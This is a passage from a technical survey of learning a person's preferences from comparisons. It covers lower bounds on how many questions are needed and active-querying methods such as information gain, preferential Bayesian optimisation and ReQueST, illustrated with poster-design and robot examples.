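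Their Proposition 1 concerns two people, each with a monotone utility that takes only the values 0 and 1. Any procedure that finds an outcome with the highest possible sum $u_1 + u_2$ at least two times out of three must exchange $2^{\Omega(d)}$ bits with the two people for some pairs of utilities. Here $d$ is the number of objectives and $\Omega(d)$ means at least some positive constant times $d$, so the number of bits grows at least exponentially with $d$.

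The proof is easiest to follow with ten objectives. There are 252 ways to give five of them equal positive levels and set the rest to zero, and none of the resulting outcomes is at least as good as another on every objective. Monotonicity therefore allows each of two people to accept any subset of these outcomes (value 1) and reject all other outcomes on the sphere (value 0). The sum of their values reaches 2 only if some outcome is acceptable to both. A procedure that maximises the sum therefore also determines whether two arbitrary subsets of 252 items overlap, and computer scientists showed around 1990 that this requires communication proportional to the number of items. With 20 objectives there are 184,756 such outcomes, and with 30 about 155 million. A comparison that allows for ties conveys at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits, so the number of comparisons must also grow exponentially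 with the number of objectives.

The proof needs two people because one person who knew her favourite could name it in eight bits. But the tournament argument gives a similar result for one person who can only compare. If only the 252 outcomes are available, a monotone taste can rank them in any order, so finding her favourite takes 251 comparisons.

Zilberstein and colleagues don't claim that real people have utilities like these, and it seems unlikely that they do. Someone with such a utility accepts one exact mix of objectives and rejects every mix that differs from it even slightly. The growth also starts slowly, and with the six objectives of the heart policies, the construction has only 20 outcomes. The proposition is a good reason not to rely on monotonicity alone when there are many objectives, but it isn't an estimate of how many questions a real person would have to answer.

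### Linear tastes

A much stronger assumption is that the utility is a weighted sum, $u(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d$, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The program then only has to learn the weights, and the minimum number of questions drops to order $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted error in the utility of any outcome.

Zilberstein and colleagues prove this minimum by counting. Because the weights add up to 1, only $d-1$ of them can vary freely, so we can choose on the order of $(1/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$ weight vectors such that any two differ by more than $2\varepsilon$ on some outcome. If two of these vectors led to the same record of answers, the program would give the same output for both and be wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ for at least one. So each vector must produce a different record. Each comparison has three possible answers (better,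 worse or the same), so $Q$ comparisons produce at most $3^Q$ records, and $Q$ must be at least about $(d-1)\log_3(1/\varepsilon)$.

This counting is nearly accurate here, though it was misleading for finding the best of $N$ posters. Each comparison of two outcomes cuts the space of possible weights with a plane, and a well-chosen plane removes a large share of what remains. According to Zilberstein and colleagues, the method in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) needs only on the order of $d \log(d/\varepsilon)$ comparisons.

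But the program must be able to choose the pairs. Suppose it already knows that one weight lies between 0.30 and 0.31. It can narrow that range only with a pair of outcomes whose order changes somewhere within it, and random draws rarely produce such a pair. Ge and colleagues prove that for many sources of ready-made pairs, no method can recover the weights without strong further assumptions, even if every answer is correct. The program can still learn to predict the person's answers to new pairs from the same source, even if its weights are wrong.

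Accept/reject questions have a similar minimum. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, consider a developer who has $m$ versions of a chatbot and sends each conversation to one of them at random. Each stakeholder has a score for every version and a threshold, and will say only whether the average score of a proposed mixture of versions meets the threshold. If the scores and thresholds are multiples of $\varepsilon$, learning one stakeholder's boundary between acceptable and unacceptable mixtures takes on the order of $m \log(1/\varepsilon)$ questions. Counting the possible boundaries shows that no method can improve on this order.

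In one case, even unlimited questions can't fully reveal a stakeholder's preferences. Suppose she only just accepts version A and rejects any mixture that contains B or C. Her answers reveal exactly which mixtures she accepts, but not whether she objects more to B or to C.

### Arbitrary tastes with fewer options

We can restrict what the program may choose instead of restricting $f$. Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues (2021), in *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities*, study decision rules, such as a classifier that labels road signs. The utility of a decision in a given situation can be any number between 0 and 1, and the utilities need not follow any pattern. The program has a sample of $n$ situations and must find a rule that does nearly as well as the best one in a fixed class. They prove that it needs to estimate utilities only for the sampled situations, provided the sample is large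 enough for the class of rules.

Ordinary comparisons can't provide those estimates, however many the program asks for. Suppose every rule in the class mislabels either the stop sign or the postbox. Asking which label is better for each object establishes both correct labels but not which mistake is worse. To learn that, the program has to ask about several situations together. Bhatia and colleagues define a $k$-comparison, in which the person sees $k$ situations with two sets of decisions and chooses the set that is better overall. The remaining loss then shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, and they prove that no method can achieve a faster rate. If some rule in the class gets every sampled situation right, this loss disappears, because the program doesn't have to weigh one mistake against another.

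For 100 situations and $k = 16$, Bhatia and colleagues' method takes about 500 questions when the answers are free of error. It uses 100 questions to find the right decisions, then a tournament of 99 to find the situation that matters most. Three rounds of 100 questions then measure how much each of the other situations matters. An early question might be whether getting this sign right eight times is worth more than getting the most important sign right four times. The last round narrows each situation's importance to within an eighth of the largest. Such comparisons are hard for a person, and Bhatia and colleagues leave open how much bias and noise a larger $k$ would add.

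### Comparisons and scores

Learning from exact numerical scores can't take many more questions than learning from comparisons, because two exact scores settle a comparison. Several theorems show that it doesn't take many fewer either, at least in how the number of questions grows.

With exact answers, the result holds for functions that are smooth and concave (a poster halfway between two others is at least as good as their average). *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (Richtárik and Mahran, 2026) treats the mirror-image problem of minimising a convex function. Let $L$ limit how sharply the function curves, let $R$ be the greatest possible distance from the starting point to the best one, and let $A = LR^2/\varepsilon$. Methods that use exact scores need on the order of $d\sqrt{A}$ evaluations when $A$ is between 32 and $d^2$, and the paper's method matches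 this up to logarithmic factors using only comparisons. Comparisons show which direction leads uphill but not how steeply, so the method uses only directions.

Real answers contain noise, and people find close pairs hardest. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, model this by assuming that a comparison between candidates whose values differ by $g$ is correct with probability at least

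$$\tfrac12 + \min\{\delta_0,\ \mu g^{a}\},$$

where $\delta_0$, $\mu$ and $a$ are constants. The probit model corresponds to $a = 1$. They consider strongly convex functions, which for the client means that her liking has a single peak and falls away from it at least as fast as a parabola. After $T$ comparisons with $a = 1$, no method can guarantee an average error below a constant times $\sqrt{d/T}$. For scores with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the corresponding limit is a constant times $\sqrt{d\sigma^2/T}$. So both errors shrink with the square root of the number of questions, and halving the error takes four times as many.

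The extra digits in a score add little here because the noise is much larger than they are. As the search approaches the peak, the candidates become nearly equal. In the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.1 gives the better poster a 52.5% chance of winning, so the program would have to repeat the comparison about 1,100 times for the majority to be right with 95% probability. Noisy scores would also have to be collected many times to tell two such posters apart. If people were right with a fixed probability above one half no matter how close the pair was ($a = 0$), the error could shrink much faster, roughly exponentially in $\sqrt{T/d}$.

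The match is less close for the number of sliders. The comparison method that Jamieson and colleagues analyse has an error of order $\sqrt{d^3/T}$, ignoring logarithms. *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2012) shows that the attainable error with noisy scores is of order $\sqrt{d^2/T}$. Going by these guarantees, comparisons could take about $d$ times as many questions as noisy scores to reach the same error, or ten times as many for the poster.

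Functions with several peaks need a different theory. Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, assume that the answers follow the Bradley–Terry model and that $f$ fits a known kernel, which is a formula for how closely the values of two candidates go together. They also assume a limit $B$ on the norm of $f$, a measure of how much it varies by the kernel's standard. They measure performance by regret, which adds up how far the candidates in each question fall short of the best one, $x^*$:

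$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{P(x^* \succ x_t) + P(x^* \succ x'_t) - 1}{2}.$$

A question adds nothing to the regret if both candidates are as good as $x^*$. With high probability, their method achieves

$$R(T) = \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{\Gamma(T)\,T}\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithms, and $\Gamma(T)$ is the most information that $T$ answers could give about $f$ under the kernel. The average regret per question is then about $\sqrt{\Gamma(T)/T}$, which goes to zero as long as $\Gamma(T)$ grows more slowly than $T$. The best bounds for noisy scores have the same form.

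In 2024, Pásztor and colleagues published an earlier bound for comparisons, of order $\Gamma(T)\kappa^2\sqrt{T}$, where $\kappa$ is one divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over all possible gaps. The inverse slope is only 4 at a gap of zero, but if $f$ runs from $-5$ to $5$, the largest gap is 10 and $\kappa$ exceeds 22,000, so $\kappa^2$ is nearly 500 million. The curve is almost flat at that gap, so answers about lopsided pairs provide little information about the gap's size. The method from Kayal and colleagues works in rounds and discards unpromising candidates after each one, so later questions involve only close pairs and a constant of 6 replaces $\kappa$. The first round still uses $\kappa$, and the guarantee applies only once $T$ exceeds a certain constant.

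These bounds also show that fewer comparisons are needed when $f$ is smoother. For the Matérn family of kernels, with smoothness parameter $\nu$, the number of comparisons grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^{2 + d/\nu}$, where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the client's chance of choosing $x^*$ over the program's output can exceed one half. The 2 in the exponent comes from noise, and $d/\nu$ is the curse of dimensionality, which weakens as $f$ becomes smoother. The lower bound for learning from scores is of the same order, but Kayal and colleagues call the match informal because that bound assumes Gaussian noise in the scores, whereas the Bradley–Terry model corresponds to Gumbel noise.

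Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) claim in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* that learning the order of $K$ candidate solutions to each of $N$ problems takes at least on the order of $NK^2\log K$ comparisons, but only $NK$ scores. For eight candidates, they estimate that this is in theory about 24 times as many comparisons as scores. This can't be a lower limit for programs that choose which pairs to compare, because each problem has only $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 28 for eight candidates, and sorting them needs just 16 error-free comparisons. The claim makes more sense if the pairs arrive at random, with many repeats. The scores also came from a language model, which can give many decimal scores without tiring.

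### Constants, averages and real tastes

The table puts ten sliders and an error of 0.1 into several of the formulas. It drops all constants and logarithmic factors, except for the logarithm in the last row, so the results aren't actual numbers of questions.

| Assumption about $f$ | Answers | Growth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, ten settings per slider | Exact | $10^d$ | $10^{10}$ |
| Slope at most 1 | Exact | $(1/2\varepsilon)^d$ | $10^7$ |
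| Matérn kernel, $\nu = 2.5$ | Noisy | $(1/\varepsilon)^{2+d/\nu}$ | $10^6$ |
| Linear | Noisy | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000 |
| Squared exponential kernel | Noisy | $(1/\varepsilon)^2$ | 100 |
| Linear | Exact | $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | 23 |

The error $\varepsilon$ refers to different quantities in different rows, so only large differences between rows are meaningful, and even those can mislead. The squared exponential kernel looks easier than a linear taste only because the rows leave out logarithmic factors. It can't really be easier, since it allows far more varied functions. The standard bound on $\Gamma(T)$ for this kernel is of order $(\log T)^{d+1}$, which is over a billion for ten sliders and 1,000 questions, so in practice it guarantees nothing.

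Constants can matter just as much in the simplest case. For six objectives and an error of 0.05, $(d-1)\log_3(1/\varepsilon)$ is about 14 questions, but the proof by Zilberstein and colleagues leaves a constant unspecified. A rough volume calculation shows only that there are at least about 70 sufficiently different weight vectors, and four questions could tell that many apart. Participants in their study answered roughly 40 questions each.

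Most of these bounds also describe the worst possible $f$, and a typical client may need far fewer questions. If a program knows how common each favourite is among clients, the average number of yes/no answers it needs is at least the entropy of that distribution. For 1,000 equally common favourites, this is about 10 bits. If half of all clients choose the same poster and the rest spread evenly over the other 999, it is about 6. Stored answers from earlier users can lower the average in this way, though a client with unusual taste may then need more questions. Averaging doesn't lower the tournament bound when all orders are equally likely, because every poster except the favourite still has to lose a comparison.

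The theorems assume that a person's taste has a certain structure, but none of them establish that it does. A client might like both a bold red poster and a pale blue one but dislike everything in between. Her preferences would then have two peaks, and a method for concave functions may settle on the lower one. Kayal and colleagues' method allows for several peaks, but someone still has to supply the right kernel. They tested it on artificial functions and on utilities taken from Yelp users' restaurant ratings, so these tests don't show whether people answer comparisons as the model assumes.

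A client's taste in posters is also unlikely to be linear, because a pale title works on a dark background and disappears on a white one. A program can allow for this by adding a weight for every pair of sliders, which raises the number of weights from 10 to 55 for ten sliders and from 30 to 465 for thirty. The minimum number of questions grows roughly in proportion. Giving every combination of sliders its own weight would take 1,023 weights for ten sliders and about a billion for thirty, so the minimum number of questions would again grow exponentially with the number of sliders. To find out whether the extra weights are worth adding for a particular client, the program can set aside some of her answers and check how well each version predicts them.

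## How to choose the next question

Late in a session, a program can already predict how the client would compare most random pairs of posters, so asking her about a random pair usually wastes her time. Active querying means choosing each question based on the answers so far. The main families of methods are interactive evolution, cutting planes, information gain and preferential Bayesian optimisation. None of them can use fewer questions than the minimums given above, but a good method comes much closer to those minimums than random questions do.

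### Interactive evolution

Interactive evolution keeps no record of past answers, only the posters currently on the screen:

1. The program shows nine random posters.
2. The client picks the one she likes best.
3. The program keeps that poster and makes eight variants of it by moving sliders at random. If she picked two favourites, it can also combine them, for example by taking the title from one and the background from the other.
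4. The program shows the new set, and they repeat the process until she is satisfied.

Dawkins's 1986 program bred its insects in roughly this way. The method uses no response model and no estimate of $f$, so it can't fail because either is wrong. It also works well if the client changes her mind, which Ou and colleagues warn can happen even when people only make comparisons. The next set of posters depends only on her latest pick, whereas a method that pools all her answers would still treat the old ones as evidence.

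Searching with random variants takes more questions. Suppose each variant moves one slider by one position, and the client always picks the poster closest to her favourite. A random poster is on average 33 positions away from her favourite, summed over the ten sliders, and the closest of the first nine is on average about 22 away. Each later round brings the poster at most one position closer, so the search takes at least about 22 more rounds on average. The counting bound for choices among nine posters is 11 rounds. The last steps are especially slow. When one slider is still one position off, each variant has a 1 in 20 chance of correcting it, so a round of eight variants succeeds about a third of the time. Larger random moves speed up the start but make these final corrections rarer.

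### Cutting planes

A cutting-plane method keeps the set of all utilities that fit the client's answers, and chooses the question that comes closest to halving it. Suppose she cares only about title size and brightness, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with weight $w$ on the title and $1-w$ on brightness. At first, $w$ could be anything from 0 to 1. The program shows one poster with title 0.6 and brightness 0.2, and another with these values swapped. She should prefer the one with the bigger title exactly when $w > 0.5$. If she picks it, the next pair should divide the remaining range at 0.75. In one such pair, the first poster's title is larger by 0.2 and the second poster is brighter by 0.6. She should prefer the first exactly when $0.2w > 0.6(1-w)$, which means $w > 0.75$. After ten answers, the range is 1/1,024 of its original width.

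With more sliders, the set of possible weights has a complicated shape whose volume is hard to calculate. The program can instead draw a large sample of weight vectors from the set and look for a pair of posters where each poster scores higher under half of the sample.

A single mistake by the client makes the program discard her true weights for good. A softer version keeps every weight vector and multiplies its probability by the chance that someone with those weights would have given the answer she gave. The program then chooses the question that it expects to remove the most probability in total, before rescaling what is left to add up to 1. This rule is called volume removal. If $P(a)$ is the program's predicted probability of answer $a$, the score of a question comes to

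$$1 - \sum_a P(a)^2,$$

which for two possible answers is highest, at one half, when both are equally likely.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proves that a question can get the highest possible volume-removal score by showing the client two identical posters. She would pick at random whatever her taste, so her answer halves the probability of every function, and rescaling restores the original probabilities. Volume removal works in practice only because the software that searches for the best question usually gets stuck on one that scores worse but is more useful.

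Near-identical options cause a similar problem. Bıyık and colleagues imagine a household robot that has to learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 divides the range in half, but nobody could tell the two speeds apart.

### Information gain

The rule that Bıyık and colleagues recommend takes the person's own uncertainty into account. The expected information from a question $q$ is

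$$I(f; a \mid q) = H(a \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_f\big[H(a \mid q, f)\big].$$

The first term is the entropy of the answer under the program's predictions, so it is large when the program can't predict what the client will say. The second is the average entropy that would remain if $f$ were known, which is large when the client herself is close to guessing. A good question is therefore one whose answer is hard for the program to predict but easy for the client to give. If the two posters are identical, both terms equal 1 bit and the gain is zero. The earlier formula for the value of a noisy comparison, $H(a) - H(p)$, is the special case in which only the order of two posters is unknown.

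For example, suppose the client has one of eight equally likely tastes. The program can ask which shade of blue she prefers for the background. Four of the tastes favour a slightly greener blue and four a slightly redder one, but the shades are so similar that she answers wrongly 20% of the time. Or the program can ask whether she prefers a plain poster or a photograph. Seven of the tastes favour the plain poster and one favours the photograph, and she answers wrongly only 2% of the time.

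For the shade of blue, the program expects each answer with probability one half, so the first term is 1 bit. The second is the entropy of a 20% error, which is 0.72 bits, and the gain is 0.28 bits. For the photograph, the program expects to hear "photograph" with probability

$$\tfrac18 \times 0.98 + \tfrac78 \times 0.02 = 0.14.$$

The entropy of a 14% chance is 0.58 bits and the entropy of a 2% error rate is 0.14 bits, so the lopsided question provides 0.44 bits of information. That is more than 1.5 times as much as the balanced question provides.

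| Split | Error rate | Bits | Chance of then naming the right taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/4 | 0% | 1.00 | 25% |
| 4/4 | 20% | 0.28 | 20% |
| 7/1 | 0% | 0.54 | 25% |
| 7/1 | 2% | 0.44 | 24.5% |

The balanced question would be the better choice if the client's error rate on it fell below about 13%. An easy question can also be balanced. If the robot's user prefers whichever speed is nearer to her ideal, a choice between 2 and 8 metres per second divides the range at 5, just as a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 does, but most people could answer the first. Information gain scores the first pair higher, while volume removal scores the two almost equally.

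Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules in simulations of four robot and driving tasks, each with 100 random sets of weights. In all four, the program learned the weights faster with information gain, and the simulated users made fewer mistakes, especially on the early questions. The researchers then tested two of the simulated tasks with 15 people and a real robot arm with 12. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule a question came from. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. This is good evidence against volume removal, but the study with people didn't include random questions, and in the simulations the error rate was only slightly lower with information gain than with random questions.

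The program can also use the same formula to decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, for example for the time it takes to answer, and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.3 bits per question, the program would ask about the photograph but not about the shade of blue. Their proof that this rule is optimal compares stopping only with asking a list of questions fixed in advance, but when later questions can depend on earlier answers, the rule can stop too soon. For example, asking which of two photographs the client prefers is of little use until she has said she wants a photograph.

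There is a similar doubt about whether asking the most informative question at each step, without planning ahead, is guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence of questions. Bıyık and colleagues argued that it is, but Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), including Bıyık, state in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that no such guarantee is known for information gain.

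### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

The examples so far assume a list of possible tastes or a weighted sum. Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values of any group of posters jointly follow a normal distribution. Its kernel usually gives similar posters similar values. The loop has four steps:

1. The program starts from the Gaussian process alone, before any answers.
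2. It shows a pair of posters and records which one the client prefers.
3. It updates its distribution over $f$ to fit all the answers so far.
4. It uses an acquisition rule, which gives every possible pair a score, to choose the next pair, and returns to step 2.

The update is the difficult step. Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, describe the standard approach, which uses the probit model. Let $x_n^+$ be the winner of comparison $n$ and $x_n^-$ the loser, let $\mathbf{f}$ list the values of all the posters shown so far, and let $K$ be the matrix of their covariances under the kernel. The program finds the values that minimise

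$$S(\mathbf{f}) = -\sum_n \ln \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x_n^+) - f(x_n^-)}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right) + \tfrac12\, \mathbf{f}^\top K^{-1} \mathbf{f}.$$

The sum is large when the values make the client's answers improbable, and the last term is large when the values are improbable under the kernel. Here $\sigma$ is the error in how she perceives each poster, so the error in the gap between two posters is $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. The exact distribution over $f$ after the answers isn't normal, so the program uses a Laplace approximation, which is a normal distribution centred on the minimum of $S$ with a spread that depends on how sharply $S$ curves there.

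The client's choice between two posters can also change the model's estimates for posters the client hasn't seen. Suppose the values of two unrelated posters $x$ and $y$ both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the client picks $x$ without error. The expected value of $x$ rises to 0.56 and that of $y$ falls to $-0.56$. If a third, unseen poster has a correlation of 0.8 with $x$ and none with $y$, its expected value rises to 0.45.

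But the standard deviation of $x$ falls only from 1 to 0.83, whereas an exact score would have reduced it to zero. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026) gives this as the reason acquisition rules for comparisons differ from the usual ones. A rule based only on uncertainty could keep selecting posters that the client has already seen.

The program also has to search over pairs, which for a ten-slider poster means choosing 20 slider positions at once. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) calls the choice of pairs the main challenge of the approach. An early solution was Thompson sampling, in which the program draws a random function from its current distribution and shows the poster with the highest value under that function. It can draw a second function to choose the other poster in the pair. The program therefore often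 shows posters that might be the best and rarely shows ones that are almost certainly bad.

### Asking in order to choose well

Information gain measures how much the program learns about $f$, but the client may only want a good poster. The expected value of information measures how much a question improves the final choice:

$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\, \max_x \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid a] \;-\; \max_x \mathbb{E}[f(x)].$$

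The last term is the expected value of the best poster the program could hand over now, and the sum is what that value would be on average after the program hears the answer. Suppose the printer has only blue ink. Asking the client whether she prefers blue or green could provide a full bit of information, but the question's EVOI is zero because the poster will be blue whatever she says.

For the last column of the table, suppose that each of the eight tastes has its own perfect poster, worth 1, and every other poster is worth 0. Without asking a question, the program has a 12.5% chance of handing over the right one. If the client makes no mistakes, either yes/no question raises this to 25%, even though one supplies nearly twice as many bits as the other. This is because the program can hand over only one of two posters, one for each possible answer, and each suits one taste in eight.

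If there is time for three questions, even splits identify the taste for certain, whereas questions that each single out one taste lead to the right poster only half the time. EVOI is usually calculated for one question at a time, so it can undervalue a question whose benefit comes later. Looking several questions ahead would fix this, but the number of possible sequences of questions and answers grows exponentially.

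Even one step ahead, EVOI is hard to calculate because the program has to find the best poster after every possible answer to every possible question. A widely used shortcut, according to *Efficient Controller Learning from Human Preferences and Numerical Data* (2026), is the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO. The program shows the pair with the largest

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{f(x), f(y)\}\big].$$

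If the client makes no mistakes, this pair also has the highest EVOI. Whichever pair the program asks about, each of the two possible answers leads it to hand over a particular poster. It would do at least as well by showing her those two posters and handing over the one she prefers. EUBO therefore favours pairs in which both posters may be very good and their values are not strongly correlated. Unlike information gain, it never selects two posters that are both almost certainly bad.

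*Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning* (Wu and Gardner, 2026) gives an exact formula for the one-step value of a comparison under a Gaussian process, a calculation researchers had thought intractable. Choosing comparisons by this value often did better than existing rules on benchmark problems, though the paper also presents a case where it does not work well. The choice among sensible rules may not matter much. *LILO* (2025), which introduces a method that accepts feedback in ordinary language, also compares several rules for choosing comparisons. The differences were small across its test problems, with 32 repetitions, and a version of EUBO did slightly better than the others.

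### Learning only what affects behaviour

Some aims fall between learning all of $f$ and finding one good candidate. For example, a robot may need to rank many movements correctly but not need to know every weight exactly. Ellis and colleagues point out that information gain treats all weights as equally important, even one that matters for only a few movements. Information gain also doesn't take into account where the robot will eventually work.

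One alternative, credited to Wilde and colleagues (2020), uses regret, which is the value lost by acting on the wrong utility. The program looks for two plausible utilities where the best movement under each scores badly under the other, and shows the person those two movements. Suppose movement A scores 10 under the first utility and 3 under the second, while movement B scores 4 and 9. Confusing the two utilities would lose 6 points either way, so it is worth asking which is right. If two utilities have different weights but the same best movement, the regret is zero and the program doesn't ask a question to tell them apart. However, the program has to find the best movement for any given utility, which can be slow.

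Ellis and colleagues generalise the idea. The designer supplies a measure $s(f, f')$ of how similarly two utilities behave, for example how well one predicts the choices of someone who has the other. The program then asks the question with the largest

$$\sum_a P(a \mid q)\; \mathbb{E}\big[s(f, f') \mid a\big],$$

where $f$ and $f'$ are two independent draws from the program's distribution after answer $a$. Once all the plausible utilities behave alike by this measure, more questions bring no benefit. Information gain turns out to be the special case in which the measure rewards only certainty about the weights.

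Ellis and colleagues tested their rule on problems where the program learns in one setting and applies the result in another. In one, it asked questions about one model of robot arm to learn where the arm should hold a spoon to feed a patient, then had to choose where a different model should hold it. In another, it used comments from a Reddit forum about pets' health to learn what makes good writing, then applied this to a forum about philosophy. Their rule beat information gain by up to 85% across these two problems and an artificial one with 15 features. The answers came from simulated people, who were right about 95% of the time, so the results show that asking relevant questions helps, but not whether real people find those questions easy. In the writing task, a measure based on predicting choices did better than one based on rankings, even when the researchers judged both by rankings,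 so choosing the measure that matches the goal doesn't always give the best result.

Sometimes the quality of the candidates shown during questioning matters too. A client can dismiss a bad poster in a second, but someone testing a hearing aid may have to wear a bad setting for a day. Cumulative regret includes these losses, whereas a measure of the final output ignores them. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method with a version for each case. In every round, the program draws a random reward function, trains a policy to do well on it, and has a person compare its behaviour with the previous policy's. If losses along the way matter, the program centres the draws on its current best estimate, so most of the behaviour it shows is good. If only the final policy matters, it centres them on zero, so they reflect only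 its uncertainty about the reward.

### Questions about invented candidates

So far, the program could show any candidate it liked. A robot can show only what it has done or can imagine doing, and the most informative behaviour may be something that nobody wants it to try. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* introduces ReQueST, a method that invents the behaviour it asks about. First, a program learns a model of its surroundings from recorded movements, so that it can predict what would follow from an action. It then composes an imaginary trajectory $\tau$ (a sequence of situations and actions) that maximises

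$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau).$$

Here $J(\tau)$ is an acquisition score, $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the learned model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The user labels each step of the trajectory as good, neutral or unsafe, and the program retrains several reward models on all the labels so far. It trains an agent on these models only once the user is satisfied.

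ReQueST uses four acquisition scores in turn to choose which trajectories to show the user. For a simulated racing car, the trajectories with the highest predicted reward showed it driving down the road and taking a bend. If the reward model had been wrong about what counts as good driving, the user would have seen the error here, before any car acted on it. The trajectories with the lowest predicted reward showed the car leaving the road as fast as possible, a useful example of unsafe behaviour that a sensible driver would never supply. Where the reward models' predictions differed most, the car drove to the edge of the road and slowed down. The fourth score favours trajectories unlike any in the data, and it produced a car standing still, because most of the recorded cars were moving.

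With $\lambda = 0$, the imaginary trajectories can become so strange that the user can't interpret them, and they may show situations that would never arise. With a very high $\lambda$, they show only ordinary driving. The best $\lambda$ varied between tasks. The experiments used simulated users and simple environments. The program gathered its recordings by moving at random, which could be dangerous for a real robot.

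*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) dealt with both limitations in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects objects. People spent 160 hours steering the agent safely to provide the recordings, then 10 hours judging imaginary trajectories, so most of the human work went into teaching the program how the world behaves. The resulting agent behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often during training than one trained by ordinary trial and error. According to the paper that introduced the original method, recordings can be reused for many later tasks in the same environment, which would spread the work of making them across those tasks.

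### Directing attention to chosen features

A program can also tell the person what to look at. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) considers a robot that has watched someone demonstrate how to carry a cup of coffee. The demonstrator kept the cup away from a laptop but paid little attention to how close it came to people. A program that treats these demonstrations as equally reliable on every point starts with a wrong estimate of how much the cup's distance from people matters, and has to use its first questions to correct it.

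Merker and colleagues use an existing method to sort the features into those that the demonstrations taught well, those they neglected, and those irrelevant to the task. The program keeps what it learned about the laptop, discards what it seemed to learn about people, and assumes a weight near zero for the irrelevant feature, the apple on the table. The remaining uncertainty is almost entirely about people, so information gain selects pairs of movements that differ in how close the robot comes to people. The program can also tell the user that this feature is uncertain and ask her to focus on it. It then assumes that the other features don't affect her answer.

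In simulations, correcting the starting beliefs improved the movements the program chose by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with ordinary information gain. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one set-up. Twelve people then answered questions with and without the corrected beliefs, and with and without the explanation. Each change significantly improved what the program learned, and combining them improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The explanations also made the questions easier and reduced the workload people reported. But the researchers told the participants which objectives to pursue and told the program which feature the demonstrations had neglected. Results would presumably be worse if the program had to identify the neglected feature itself, or if people answered from their own preferences.

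The explanations also have a disadvantage. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, simulated performance with explanations rose at first and then declined. If the client judges posters only by their titles, her answers show whether she likes large titles but not how much title size matters compared with brightness. Some participants also wanted to weigh the features against each other, and participants overall had no significant preference for receiving explanations. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the program becomes less uncertain, but they have not yet tested how people react to instructions that change.

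### When the response model is wrong

Active querying uses the response model both to choose the question and to interpret the answer. Suppose the program assumes that the client answers the photograph question wrongly 2% of the time, but the question is confusing and she errs 20% of the time. If she says "photograph", the program calculates an 87.5% chance that she has the one taste that favours it. The correct figure is 36%. The program also chose this question over others because the model predicted a reliable answer, so the mistaken error rate led it to the question where that mistake does the most harm.

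The rule for easy questions has the same weakness. If the program assumes that the client never makes mistakes, the second term of the information gain is always zero, and the program goes back to choosing questions that give even splits, including those whose options she can't tell apart. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as its model of the person, and suggest learning a separate model for each user.

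More answers may not help if the client's taste isn't one of the eight on the list. The probabilities of those eight must add up to 1, so the program can still assign nearly all the probability to one of them. Its questions may not reveal the error, because it chooses them only to tell the eight apart. As a precaution, the program can mix in a few random questions, which add little work and let it check its predictions on pairs that its model did not select.

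### High dimensions

With many sliders and few answers, most of the space remains uncertain, and a program that searches all of it uses up its questions on distant regions. Menn and colleagues address this with methods that search near the best candidate found so far.

Their most robust method, TuRPBO, draws a box around the current best candidate and looks for challengers inside it. The box grows after several challengers in a row win and shrinks after several lose. Another method, PrefSQP, compares the current candidate with random neighbours, one for each dimension, and uses the Gaussian process to estimate the slope and curvature of $f$ there. It then moves towards the maximum that these estimates imply.

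On artificial functions with up to 96 dimensions, local search did best when there were many dimensions and $f$ changed sharply over short distances. TuRPBO also found the best final policies for two simulated walking robots, with 33 and 102 parameters. On very smooth functions, local search had less of an advantage, and from a poor starting point it could get stuck on a minor peak. The robot searches therefore started from the best of a set of random trials, five per parameter. Without that start, purely local methods were less reliable.

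These methods still require many answers from a person. Menn and colleagues allowed ten comparisons per dimension, or 1,020 for the larger robot, after 510 random trials. All the answers came from a formula with added noise, and the researchers caution that such tests don't fully capture how people's preferences work. For a single client with 102 sliders, finding out which few she cares about would probably help more.

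### The cost of computing the next question

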